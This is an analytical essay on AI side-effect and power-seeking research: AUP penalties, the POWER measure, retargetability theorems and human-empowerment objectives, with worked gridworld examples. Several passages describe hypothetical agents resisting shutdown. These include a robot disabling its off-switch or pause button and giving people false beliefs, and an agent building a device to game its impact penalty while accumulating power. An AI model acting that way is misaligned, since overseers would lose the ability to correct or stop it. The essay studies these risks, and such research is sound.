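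The faulty reward is also not a permutation of the one the designers wanted. The corrected reward gives 1 only in Out-whole, so it has one rewarded state instead of two and belongs to a different orbit. That orbit contains four goals. Going around is optimal for two of them, and going straight is optimal for one. The theorem covers each orbit separately, but it doesn't describe the step from the correct goal to the faulty one, which is what matters in the iterated game behind AUP.

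The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, bases the objection on motivation, arguing that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. In his example, an agent values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it shuts itself down. Swapping two of these numbers produces a different agent that enters a room instead, but its behavior is not direct evidence about the original agent.

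Thorstad considers a more charitable reading, that the agent is lucky to have values that favour shutdown because slightly different training could easily have produced one of the permuted versions. He finds this hard to assess. The reading requires that a small change in the process that creates goals could produce the permuted ones, whereas the theorem treats swapping any two states as equally simple. Giving a broken vase the reward meant for a whole one may be an easy mistake, but giving the reward for finishing a task to an arbitrary moment halfway through it probably isn't.

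### Agents that don't maximize reward

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) keeps the method of counting permutations but drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. It considers any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a utility function or the reward used in training, and makes some outcomes more likely than others. Such a procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to a second if a single permutation turns every parameter that favours the first set into one that favours the second. In every orbit, at least as many parameters then favour the second set as the first.

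Turner and Tadepalli's opening example is the video game Pac-Man, reduced to three final outcomes: dying to a ghost, eating an apple and eating a cherry. A utility function can assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in six ways. Two of the six give the ghost the highest utility, and the other four favour a fruit. Swapping the ghost's utility with the apple's turns the two that favour the ghost into the two that favour the apple, and swapping it with the cherry's turns them into the two that favour the cherry. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if $n$ permutations each turn the parameters (here, utility functions) that favour the smaller set of outcomes into ones that favour the larger set, and none of the results coincide, then at least $n$ times as many parameters favour the larger set. Proposition 6.6 didn't provide such a ratio.

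The procedure doesn't have to be intelligent to be retargetable. A rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses the ghost only when the number is 1 is retargetable, and so is one that picks an outcome at random. A rule that chooses the ghost for every number is not. The designers in the iterated game also rely on some form of retargetability, since correcting a reward is useless if the agent behaves the same way afterwards.

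Turner and Tadepalli consider Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player explores rooms and collects items. Suppose the agent maximizes a reward that depends only on what the screen shows after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most permutations of any such reward make leaving the room optimal.

A designer would be unlikely to write a separate reward for every possible screen. Turner and Tadepalli also examine a reward that gives each type of item a fixed number of points, which reduces the parameter to four numbers. They argue that if an agent can find the sword but stays in the first room with the key, the key must be worth more, so swapping the two values sends the agent out for the sword. A less capable training algorithm may never discover a way out of the room, in which case swapping rewards can't make the agent leave.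 They cite DQN as an algorithm with this limitation and Go-Explore as one that probably explores well enough to be retargetable. They reason about these algorithms instead of training agents with permuted rewards.

They conclude that better reinforcement learning may produce stronger tendencies to seek power, because better algorithms can learn to bring about more kinds of outcome. Extending this to a trained agent's internal goals, which they call speculation, requires that different rewards train different goals into the agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities.

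The framework also lets researchers restrict the parameters to a plausible set, but then the permuted parameters must belong to that set too. Suppose the only plausible rewards for the robot are "be outside" and "be outside with the vase whole". No permutation turns one into the other, so the theorem doesn't apply. Retargetability therefore replaces the assumption that agents are optimal with a weaker one, but researchers must still specify which goals are plausible.

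### What the permutations exchange

Even after choosing a set of parameters, someone has to decide whether they apply to actions or outcomes. In Montezuma's Revenge, suppose the character can start by going up, down, left or right, or by jumping, and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If a procedure assigns a reward to each action and picks the highest, it will choose one of the four fatal actions for most permutations of the rewards. If it assigns the rewards to later outcomes instead, most permutations make it optimal to go down and stay alive. Turner and Tadepalli therefore distinguish retargetability across actions from retargetability across outcomes, and consider the former less worrying but also less useful in practice.

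Thorstad raises a similar problem for states. Suppose shutdown leads to a large network called Dreamland, where the agent can move freely between harmless states, such as counting sheep, but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so most permutations favour entering it. If agents behaved this way, designers could remove the danger by giving them a Dreamland. If agents instead value all of Dreamland's states alike, and so don't seek it out, the number of states doesn't predict behaviour. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second answer, but points out that it also undermines the argument that agents avoid shutdown because it is only one state.

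Changing how states are described can have the same effect. Suppose each state also records every button the robot has pressed. A robot outside the locked door can still press buttons, and each sequence now leads to a different state with its own random reward. If the same number of buttons work in every state, every state has the same pattern of possible futures. With IID rewards, all states then have the same POWER, even though the room has not changed. Averaging over a reward distribution therefore measures control only if the states differ in ways that could plausibly matter to someone with a goal.

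### Ignorance about an agent's goals

One reason to treat all permutations as equally likely is that we may know nothing about an agent's goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, builds a definition of randomly generated goals on this idea. He assigns utilities between 0 and 1 to a finite set of final outcomes and places three conditions on their distribution:

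- Exchanging the utilities of outcomes doesn't change the probability of a goal.
- Every region of possible goals has some probability, however small.
- A goal that values all outcomes equally has probability zero, because an agent with such a goal would have nothing to pursue.

Tarsney doesn't require the utilities to be uniform or independent. His first condition is that every version in an orbit is equally likely. Orbits alone don't include this assumption, which is needed to turn a count of versions into a probability. But the condition suits someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals, and designers who know how they trained the agent usually know something about them.

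He then compares several definitions of power by how strongly they predict an agent's choices. One closely resembles Proposition 6.6. Under this definition, an agent has at least as much power in one situation as in another if some relabelling of outcomes turns all the options in the second into options in the first. An agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the situation with more power in this sense as the other one, but not necessarily more likely.

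Tarsney shows this with an example that has three outcomes. Going up gives them probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the up option into the first down option, and going down also offers a second option, so it gives more power. But the third outcome always has the same probability, so the agent should go up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the second. These preferences are equally likely under a symmetric distribution, so the extra option doesn't make going down more likely to be the better choice.

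Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also starts from randomly selected desires and finds that instrumental rationality still creates biases, including towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving one's desires. In replies to readers, Gallow describes two opposing effects of an action that allows more choices later. More plans begin with this action, which makes it more likely to be part of the best one. But later choices are harder to predict, which counts against it. He had no idea which effect would be stronger in a particular decision.

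He invited readers who disagreed to challenge his probability distribution over desires and propose another, since the rest was standard decision theory. His distribution treats the agent's satisfaction in one possible world as independent of its satisfaction in any other. This is as questionable as giving each sheep in Dreamland a separate random value, because an agent would probably value two nearly identical worlds similarly.

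For some comparisons, the choice of distribution hardly matters. If one situation offers every option that a second does, plus others, the first serves every goal at least as well. Tarsney proves that an agent with a random goal is strictly more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the second's range in every direction, so that any mix of chances available in the second can be shifted slightly towards any outcome, an agent with almost any goal will choose the first. Tarsney uses these cases to support the idea that survival and all-purpose resources are useful for many goals, though he admits that real choices seldom fit them exactly, since most actions close off some possibilities.

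In the robot's room, Start offers every long-run outcome that the other states do. But at Beside the robot can no longer break the vase, and at Out-broken it can no longer have the vase whole. Neither of these two states includes all the options of the other, so saying that Beside gives the robot more power than Out-broken requires some judgement about which goals are possible or how likely they are.

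## What else was kept, changed or dropped between the penalty and POWER

Once the goals are chosen, AUP and POWER both start from the attainable utilities of those goals but combine them differently. Neither the AUP paper nor the POWER paper works out how the two results are related, but their definitions are close enough to derive an exact link in a few lines.

### From the penalty to a difference in POWER

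Take one auxiliary goal $R$ that assigns rewards to states, as the random goals in the gridworlds did. Let $s_a$ be the state an action leads to and $s_0$ the state a no-op leads to. Both Q-values begin with the reward of the present state, so it cancels in the difference:

$$Q_R(s,a) - Q_R(s,\text{no-op}) = \gamma\left(V^*_R(s_a) - V^*_R(s_0)\right).$$

Rearranging the definition of POWER gives the average optimal value of any state as

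$$V^*_{\text{avg}}(s) = \mu + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\text{POWER}(s),$$

where μ is the average reward of that state. With IID rewards, μ is the same for $s_a$ and $s_0$, so it cancels too. Averaging the first equation over the reward distribution then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_R\left[Q_R(s,a) - Q_R(s,\text{no-op})\right] = \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\left(\text{POWER}(s_a) - \text{POWER}(s_0)\right).$$

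If the outcomes are uncertain, each POWER on the right becomes an average over the possible next states.

At γ = 0.9, the factor in front is 8.1. In the robot's room with uniform rewards, POWER is about 0.79 at Start, 0.67 at Beside and 0.5 at Out-broken. Compared with a no-op at Start, going around the vase therefore lowers average attainable utility across goals by about 1.0, and going straight through it does so by about 2.35.

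The link between the penalty and POWER doesn't require independent rewards, but every state must have the same average reward. Otherwise an extra term appears, because AUP includes the reward of the state the agent moves into and POWER doesn't.

This equation uses the signed change, in which gains and losses cancel. AUP takes the absolute value of the change for each goal before adding, so its mean penalty per goal is at least as large as the signed change and can be much larger.

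Suppose a no-op leads to shutdown, a terminal state with a POWER of 1/2, but the robot can instead move to a state like Beside, where it can stay or leave for good. That state has a POWER of 2/3, so the signed change is 8.1 × 1/6 = 1.35. Now suppose a lift is carrying the robot to a sealed room, but the robot can get off early into a different one. Both rooms are terminal states with a POWER of 1/2, so the signed change is 0. The mean penalty per goal is still 0.9 × 10 × 1/3 = 3, because each room's value is ten times its random reward, two uniform random rewards differ by 1/3 on average, and the difference is discounted for one step.

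The table splits both cases into gains and losses, averaged over all goals.

| Case, at γ = 0.9 | Mean gain | Mean loss | Gain minus loss (8.1 × change in POWER) | Gain plus loss (AUP's penalty per goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape shutdown into a state like Beside | 2.14 | 0.79 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Enter one sealed room instead of another | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 | 3.00 |

AUP penalizes changing rooms slightly more than escaping shutdown, while POWER changes only when the robot escapes. Getting off the lift leaves the robot with as much ability as before, but for different goals. Similarly, a sawmill converted into a flour mill may be useful for as many purposes, but it no longer cuts wood.

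In the iterated game, such a change can be as bad as a loss of power. If the designers' correct goal depends on the room the lift was going to, getting off ruins it, even if some other goal gains as much. A penalty based only on changes in POWER wouldn't penalize the robot for this. That may be acceptable if the worry is that an agent will take over, since changing rooms doesn't make the robot any more powerful. But such a penalty would miss some of the side effects that AUP was designed to prevent.

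POWER kept AUP's leniency towards actions the agent can undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states each lead to the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. This bound and the earlier one on attainable utility both hold because an agent in the worse state can always step back to the better one.

### The remaining choices

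| Choice | AUP's penalty | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses | Adds them together | Lets them cancel |
| What gets a number | An action, compared with a no-op in the same state | A single state, without any comparison |
| Rescaling | Divides by SCALE, which varies from state to state | Multiplies by (1 − γ)/γ, which is the same in every state |
| After the end of an episode | Every goal is worth 0 | The final state keeps paying its reward |
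| Meaning of ability | Optimal value, which the agent estimates by learning | Optimal value |
| Whose ability | The agent's | The agent's |

Dropping the no-op lets POWER cover environments in which the agent always has to do something. On AXRP, Turner gave the example of a branching tree, where the agent always moves forward and has to close off some options at each fork. Every state in the tree has a POWER, and the two sides of a fork have equal POWER if they are alike. AUP would penalise going right if someone labelled "left" as the no-op, even though neither direction is inaction.

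Without a no-op to compare against, POWER also can't separate what the agent did from what would have happened anyway. If a broken machine lowers the robot's POWER, the drop is the same whether the robot smashed the machine or lightning struck it. AUP penalizes the robot only for smashing it, because the lightning would have struck after a no-op too.

SCALE corrects for the size of the rewards, and (1 − γ)/γ corrects for the growth of discounted totals. In the lift example, SCALE corrects for both. It averages 5 per goal, so with many goals the rescaled penalty is close to 3/5, or 0.6. At γ = 0.99, the penalty per goal rises to 33 and SCALE to 50, so the ratio is 0.66. The factor (1 − γ)/γ doesn't correct for reward size, so multiplying every reward by 10 also multiplies POWER by 10.

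A drawback of dividing by SCALE is that it penalizes an agent with poor prospects more for the same loss. If a goal's attainable utility falls by 1, the loss counts as 0.2 where SCALE is 5 per goal, but as 0.1 where SCALE is 10. POWER instead multiplies by (1 − γ)/γ, which is the same in every state and so never changes how two states rank.

### What happens after the end

In AUP's gridworld tests, reaching the goal or being switched off ends the episode, and every auxiliary goal is worth 0 from then on. The random rewards lie between 0 and 1, so 0 is the lowest possible value. The POWER paper instead treats the end as a state that leads only to itself and gives its reward forever. Turner and colleagues model death in Pac-Man this way, as a "game over" state that shows the final configuration of the game. Some goals give that state a higher reward than any other, so dying is optimal for those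 goals.

The AUP paper isn't entirely consistent about this. In its off-switch example, Turner and colleagues describe shutdown as a terminal state, as the POWER paper does. Shutdown is worth 0 there only because the one auxiliary goal rewards the agent for being on. A random goal over the same states would probably give shutdown some positive reward.

Giving an ended episode a value of 0 makes the penalty depend on where the reward scale starts. Turner and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every auxiliary reward leaves PENALTY unchanged, but the proof assumes that rewards continue forever. If rewards run from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, ending the episode becomes the best outcome for every goal. This would reverse one of the ablation results. Decrease AUP disables the off-switch because avoiding shutdown never lowers any goal's attainable utility. With negative rewards, avoiding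 shutdown would nearly always lower it, so the penalty would discourage Decrease AUP from disabling the switch.

The POWER paper's convention doesn't have this problem, because adding a constant to every reward raises the POWER of every state equally. The convention also makes the paper's claim about shutdown more informative. If shutdown were worth 0 and everything else were worth more, staying on would be better under every goal simply because of how the researchers had set up the rewards. When shutdown is an ordinary state with its own random reward, a very patient agent that could instead stay in any of fifty other states would prefer shutdown for one goal in 51.

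This requires treating a goal as a preference about how the world turns out, including after the agent has stopped acting. People can have such preferences, as when someone leaves money to a museum. But an agent that values only what it experiences would have no reason to rank one shutdown above another. The convention used in AUP's tests suits that kind of agent better.

### Ability as the best possible performance

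Both methods define ability as optimal value, which is too generous in cases like the lottery. The variant of POWER for agents with limited knowledge relies on a function called pol, which takes a goal and a discount rate and returns the policy the agent would actually follow. Leaving out a technicality about limits, Turner and colleagues define

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}(s,\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V_R^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s',\gamma)\right],$$

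where $s'$ is the next state under that policy and $V_R^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}$ is the value the policy achieves. Ordinary POWER is the special case in which pol always returns an optimal policy.

The variant can reverse a ranking. In the two-room example, the right room has more POWER, but for an agent that hasn't found the two rare actions, the right room scores 1/2 on the variant and the left room scores 2/3.

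Specifying pol is difficult because it has to return a policy for every possible goal, including goals nobody has given the agent. A program trained to play Pac-Man for points has a policy for that one reward, and its behaviour doesn't show what it would do if its goal were to collect only cherries. Researchers could retrain it for each goal, but then they would be measuring the training method as well as the program.

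AUP avoids some of this in practice because its agents learn their Q-values. The formula uses optimal values, but the Q-table contains estimates learned from the agent's experience. A route the agent has never found adds nothing to those estimates, so the penalty is based on something closer to known ability than to ordinary POWER. The drawback is that an agent that hasn't discovered what a machine can do may receive only a small penalty for breaking it.

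Unlike the variant, though, the penalty doesn't register learning itself, because it always compares two estimates from the same table.

### The agent's ability and other people's

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Turner why AUP measures what the robot can do rather than what people can do, since the people who wanted a vase are the ones who lose something when a robot breaks it. Turner defended measuring the robot's abilities, partly because a person's available actions are hard to quantify, but acknowledged that the robot's abilities and people's can differ. For instance, a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner.

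Like the penalty, POWER is defined from the agent's point of view, although the research had by then turned to whether agents would take power from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that farsighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also write that nobody yet understands formally "if, when, or why" seeking POWER disempowers other agents. A measure of one agent's options can't settle this because it doesn't show how other agents' options change.

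Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, and the forum posts leading up to it, extended POWER to a human and an AI that share a world. They couldn't simply use optimal value for both agents. What is optimal for one depends on what the other does, and there may be several combinations in which neither can improve by changing its own behaviour. They avoided the problem by letting the agents learn in turn:

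1. For each of its possible goals, the human learns the best policy while the AI acts at random.
2. The human's policies are then frozen, and the AI learns the best response to them for each of its own goals.
3. The human's POWER is the normalized average value of its frozen policies now that the AI is acting on its goals. The AI's POWER is the corresponding average for its best responses.

The order represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behavior seems fixed. This is a pessimistic assumption, since the human never adapts to the AI. The definition is of little use for analyzing two roughly equal opponents, such as chess players.

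They tested it on a three-by-three grid. Each agent could be in any of the nine cells, so there were 81 joint states. When both agents always had the same goal, their POWER was identical in every state. The human's POWER was slightly higher with the AI in the centre and the human in a corner (0.921) than the other way round (0.914), because the AI could use the better position for both of them. When the goals were independent, the correlation between the agents' POWER across the 81 states was about −0.5, so states that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. When the experimenters mixed the two cases, the correlation in POWER rose to zero only once the correlation between the agents' rewards reached about 0.2.

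They found the conflict remarkable because the agents couldn't block or push each other and could even occupy the same cell. It arose because each random goal assigned a separate reward to every joint state, so the human's reward depended on both agents' positions. An AI that went where its own goal required would therefore often reduce the human's reward. If each agent had cared only about its own position, neither could have affected the other, and the correlation would have been zero. The experiment shows that unrelated goals can produce conflict, but only when they concern the same things.

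### Measuring what people can do

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure people's ability directly and propose a robot with no task of its own that tries to increase that ability. In a later version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive much of the measure from axioms. They also criticize AUP and relative reachability for measuring what an action rules out from the agent's perspective. But the proposal keeps one of AUP's main ideas, because the robot considers a wide range of goals that people might have, without knowing or guessing what anybody actually wants.

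A goal here is a set of states the person might want to reach. For each goal $g$, the robot estimates $C^g(s)$, the discounted probability that the person will attain it from state $s$. The person's power in the 2026 version is

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C^g(s)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1.$$

Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2, which squares the probabilities and so favours reliable options. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. A person who can choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible results, can reach four goals with probability 1/2 each, which gives log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits. Every $C^g$ lies between 0 and 1, so no goal can dominate the total by having larger rewards, as the carpenter's or the gardener's could.

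Suppose a fully capable person takes the robot's place in the room with the vase, and reaching each of the four states is a possible goal. At γ = 0.9, the person has about 1.71 bits of power at Start, 0.86 at Beside and 0 in either outside state. This measure ranks the states in the same order as POWER, and has the advantage of giving zero power to somebody who can't do anything.

The measure also reintroduces a fault that Turner had found in reachability, because it counts a goal as attained once the person gets there, however briefly. A person who can move to a neighbouring state and stay there has 0.86 bits, and so does one who has to come straight back, but POWER is higher for the first. The measure also counts goals that the present state already satisfies in full, while POWER leaves out the present reward.

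The largest departure from POWER is that the 2025 version doesn't require people to act optimally. A person sometimes acts out of habit and otherwise chooses better actions more often than worse ones. Because people make mistakes, extra options can reduce power. Suppose each of several buttons fulfils a different goal, and a person is about 20 times as likely to press the right one as any particular wrong one. With ζ = 2, the robot would offer about 19 buttons. Heitzig and Potham present this as avoiding an overwhelming choice, but the person would press the right button only about 53% of the time. Many people would probably prefer fewer buttons if that meant making fewer mistakes.

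The proposal also has to combine the power of different people, which POWER doesn't have to do. The 2025 version gives the most weight to the people with the least power. If one person's power falls from one bit to zero, no gain to someone who already has at least one bit can make up for it.

Heitzig and Potham tested the method in a small gridworld where a locked door separated a person from part of the grid. Every open cell counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without being told where the person wanted to go. The experiment shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour. But it had only one person and one obstacle, so it hardly tests the parts of the objective about mistakes and fairness.

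To measure human ability, Heitzig and Potham's robot needs a model of how people behave for each goal they might have. The 2026 version takes this model as given. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham warned that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model of the world, particularly of human behaviour. For example, a robot that overestimated how well people cope with a new machine would judge that the machine had empowered them even if it had only confused them.

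Measuring people's power instead of the robot's still leaves the robot with a reason to preserve its own. If a robot helps people attain their goals, destroying it makes them less powerful. Heitzig and Potham therefore expect the robot to disable a button that would destroy it, unless people are very unlikely to press the button. They think it might disable its pause button too if it considers itself very empowering. The robot might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them attain more goals. AUP with rollouts measures the robot's own ability, so it penalizes the robot for disabling its off-switch no matter how useful the robot believes it is.

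## What the theory of POWER gave back to side-effect research

Turner developed POWER partly to explain why random goals had worked. AUP is reliable only if a change in the attainable utility of the sampled goals indicates a change for the correct goal, which nobody has written down. The theorems about POWER concern averages over goals and counts of permutations, so they don't by themselves settle whether it does.

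### From most goals to the right one

The theory makes part of Turner's early intuition precise. If an action only removes options, it cannot raise the attainable utility of any goal, including the correct one. Proposition 6.6 extends this comparison to states where one has a copy of the other's options, but the result holds only for most permutations. Turner and colleagues also remark that optimal policies tend not to break a vase at once, because that would leave the agent with fewer options.

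In the robot's room, this gives the robot a reason to go around, but the reason has little to do with the vase. Beside has more POWER than Out-broken because the robot still has a choice there. Once the robot has left, its POWER is 1/2 whether or not the vase is broken, although the corrected reward is 10 if the vase is whole and 0 if it is broken. The theory therefore gives the robot a reason to put off the choice, but no reason to make the one the designers want.

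The average loss can differ much more from the loss for the correct goal. Suppose a very patient agent can move to any of 1,000 states and stay there, and one action puts a single state out of reach. With uniform random rewards, the agent's POWER falls from 1000/1001 to 999/1000, a loss of about one millionth. If the correct goal gives a reward only in the lost state, its attainable utility falls to zero. This example is consistent with the theorems. Sampling thirty random goals would probably not reveal the damage either, because there is only about a 3% chance that any of them has its highest reward in that state.

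The gap would close if we assumed that the correct goal was one more draw from the distribution that produced the auxiliary goals. Its expected change would then equal the expected penalty per goal, and by Markov's inequality, the chance that it changes by more than ten times that amount would be at most one in ten. But this argument doesn't use POWER, and the assumption is poor for designers who care about vases and hardly at all about most other differences between states.

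Turner and his co-authors don't claim to have closed the gap. In their 2021 paper, they still describe the correlation between goals as something the earlier work on AUP "speculate[s]" about. In the introduction to his 2022 thesis, which contains both AUP and the theory of POWER, Turner calls it a "hope" that an agent able to optimize random goals will remain able to optimize the correct one.

### When the true goal arrives late

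Another chapter of the thesis starts from the iterated game instead of random goals. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022), a separate paper based on the same work, describes a game between a human and an assistant. Both see the state of the environment, but only the human knows the true reward function. The assistant knows only the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ from which the function is drawn, until the human announces the whole function at a random time step $t$. A driver waiting for a customer is in a similar position, and should wait somewhere convenient for many possible trips.

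After the announcement, the assistant should simply pursue the true goal as well as it can. The open question is how it should act beforehand. Turner and colleagues prove that the value of any earlier behaviour, rescaled by 1 − γ, is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i\,\bar{R}(s_i)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\,\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_t,\gamma)\right],$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average of the possible reward functions and $s_i$ is the state at step $i$. The proof is short. Before the announcement, the assistant can't tell the possible goals apart, so it expects the average reward. At the announcement, its position is worth the average optimal value, which one can rewrite in terms of POWER. The formula gives POWER a definite practical meaning, as the value of where the agent happens to be standing when it finds out what people want.

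Suppose that the robot at Start considers the two rewards from the vase example equally likely, and that the designers will announce the true one after its first step. With γ = 0.9, going straight is worth 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 0) = 4.5, a no-op is worth about 7.7, and going around is worth 8.1. The robot goes around, since from Beside it can do equally well at either goal. If it were more than 90% sure that the designers only wanted it outside, it would go through the vase. So the robot is cautious only if the distribution gives enough weight to goals that involve the vase.

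With IID rewards, the average reward is the same everywhere, so the first part of the formula no longer affects the robot's choice. The robot should then do whatever gives it the most POWER when the announcement comes, which here means waiting at Start, and the task plays no role. AUP, by contrast, combines a specific task reward with random goals unrelated to the task. The game would include the task only if the possible true goals averaged out to the task reward, and purely random goals don't.

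Turner and colleagues come closest to AUP when the announcement has the same probability $p$ at every step. The time already spent waiting then says nothing about the time left, so the assistant can follow a fixed rule for each state. They show that it should maximize

$$\bar{R}(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s_i^{\text{base}}) - V^*_R(s_i)\right],$$

with future steps discounted by (1 − p)γ. Here $s_i^{\text{base}}$ is the state the agent would have reached by step $i$ if it had followed some baseline policy from the beginning, such as doing nothing. (If chance affects that state, the formula averages over it.) The factor p/(1 − p) plays the part of λ. It is 1/9 if the designers expect to correct the agent after ten steps and 1 if they expect to do so after two, so the agent should be more cautious when a correction is likely to come soon.

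Despite the resemblance, this formula doesn't justify AUP's penalty. It has no absolute value, so it rewards gains in average attainable utility as much as it penalizes losses. The choice of baseline also doesn't affect which policy is best, because the agent can't influence the baseline. But in the ablation, the baseline determined whether an agent put the vase back on the belt, and penalizing gains as well as losses determined whether it left its off-switch alone. Turner and colleagues concede that these choices remain "more of an art than a science" and that they haven't derived any existing method as a solution to the game.

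The game doesn't model the off-switch, because the human's announcement arrives whatever the assistant does. Turner and his co-authors note that an assistant that maximizes its POWER in the real world might prevent the correction, or wander so far away that people can't easily reach it.

### A test with a thousand new goals

Turner and colleagues used the game to score agents in two of the original gridworlds, Options and Damage. An ordinary agent followed the best policy for the task reward, and an AUP agent trained with 20 random auxiliary goals. The researchers assumed that the designers revealed the true goal after ten steps. Each agent's score was the reward it had already collected under that goal plus the discounted optimal value of the state it had reached.

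They did this for 1,000 new random goals, for the correct goal (1 for being at the target, −2 for the side effect), and for the correct goal with its signs reversed. The table gives the AUP agent's score minus the ordinary agent's.

| | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of random goals on which AUP did better | 78% | 49% |
| Mean difference on random goals | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Median difference on random goals | 10.27 | −0.03 |
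| Difference on the correct goal | 472 | 495 |
| Difference on the reversed goal | −2 | −20 |

At the discount rate of 0.996, rewards between 0 and 1 can add up to at most 250, so a mean difference of 15.59 is about 6% of the possible range. The small losses on the reversed goal fit the idea of delaying a choice, since an agent that hasn't yet pushed the crate into the corner can still do so if people turn out to want that.

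The results for Damage count against the idea that random goals stand in for the correct one. Sparing the person made an enormous difference to the correct goal, but it hurt random goals about as often as it helped them. Turner and his co-authors say they don't know why the two worlds differ. One possible reason is that while the person paces, the state keeps changing even if the agent stands still, so the agent can't stay in the state with the highest reward, as it can once the person has disappeared. AUP can still penalize the collision because it adds up the size of the change for each goal, so gains for some goals don't cancel losses for others.

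Another experiment makes even this explanation doubtful. The researchers removed the absolute value from the penalty, which leaves the average signed change, a quantity closely tied to POWER. The agent behaved exactly as before. Yet the formula they print rewards the agent for losing ability, so in Options it should have encouraged the agent to push the crate into the corner. They describe the penalty as one on changes in average optimal value, and the result in Options would make more sense if they had penalized the size of the average change in either direction. The researchers don't discuss the discrepancy.

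### Paying the agent for future tasks

Two years earlier, Krakovna and colleagues had developed a method from a similar starting point. They assume that a second, unknown task will begin where the agent's first one ends, so an agent that breaks a vase can't complete any future task that needs it. They draw the future task uniformly from all possible goal states. A task is worth $\gamma^N$ if the agent can reach its goal state in $N$ steps, and nothing if it can't. The agent receives the average of these values as an extra reward, multiplied by a constant that the researchers set as high as they can without stopping the agent from finishing its first task.

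In the robot's room at γ = 0.9, this average is about 0.90 at Start, 0.48 at Beside and 0.25 in either outside state. The robot therefore has a reason to go around the vase, but a stronger one to stay inside.

The extra reward also creates what Krakovna and colleagues call an interference incentive, any reason other than the current task to depart from the default course of events. Some future tasks might involve the sushi on the conveyor belt, so the agent gains by keeping it from the hungry person. To remove this incentive, they imagine a second agent that did nothing during the current task. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both agents have reached the goal. If chance plays no part, the future task is then worth the smaller of the two agents' values, so the real agent earns nothing for abilities it wouldn't have had by default. They prove that in such environments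 doing nothing maximizes the extra reward, and that the incentives match those of relative reachability.

The researchers compared the future-task reward with a simpler one, given for staying able to return to the starting state. The simpler reward doesn't help when the task requires something irreversible, because the agent loses the reward anyway and then has no reason to avoid further damage. In one gridworld, the agent had to move a box out of its way. The agent rewarded for reversibility pushed the box into a corner, while the agent rewarded for future tasks pushed it to the side. Both versions of the future-task agent avoided side effects when the researchers calculated the reward exactly, but the version without the imaginary second agent took the sushi in every episode.

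The results were less reliable when a neural network replaced the exact calculation. In the largest world, where the exact method ran out of memory, the agent using the network caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

Turner and colleagues describe this work as approximately a special case of their game, in which each possible true goal is to be in one particular state. That is a fair description of the version that takes the sushi. If people might later want the sushi on the belt, an agent that only waits for instructions does well to keep it there. The game explains why an agent should keep its options, but it includes no rule against interfering with what would have happened otherwise, so that rule has to come from elsewhere.

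Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, objected that AUP and the future-task method both consider only the agent's own future abilities. They still averaged over value functions, but used those of others who will act in the environment afterwards. In one version, the agent loses reward if it leaves others worse off than they were at the start, but gains nothing for leaving them better off. They noted that such an agent might still cause harm and do just enough good elsewhere to offset it. A larger problem is that designers have to supply a distribution over what others value, and random goals were attractive because they seemed to make this unnecessary.

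### Penalizing success at the agent's own goal

Late in his *Reframing Impact* series, Turner proposed abandoning random auxiliary goals for very capable agents. He worried that such an agent could exploit the difference between the auxiliary goals and its real one. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. The agent could build a machine that watches it and, whenever it pursues survival for its own sake, limits its chances of survival to their old level. Its measured ability to stay switched on would remain constant while it gained as much power as it liked for its real goal.

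According to the catastrophic convergence conjecture, an agent seeks power because power helps with its own goal. Turner therefore suggested monitoring that goal directly. Since losing ability at its own goal is the agent's problem and not the designers', he penalized only gains:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\max\left(\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s_a)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s_0)\right],\,0\right)}{V^*_R(s) - Q^*_R(s,\text{no-op})}.$$

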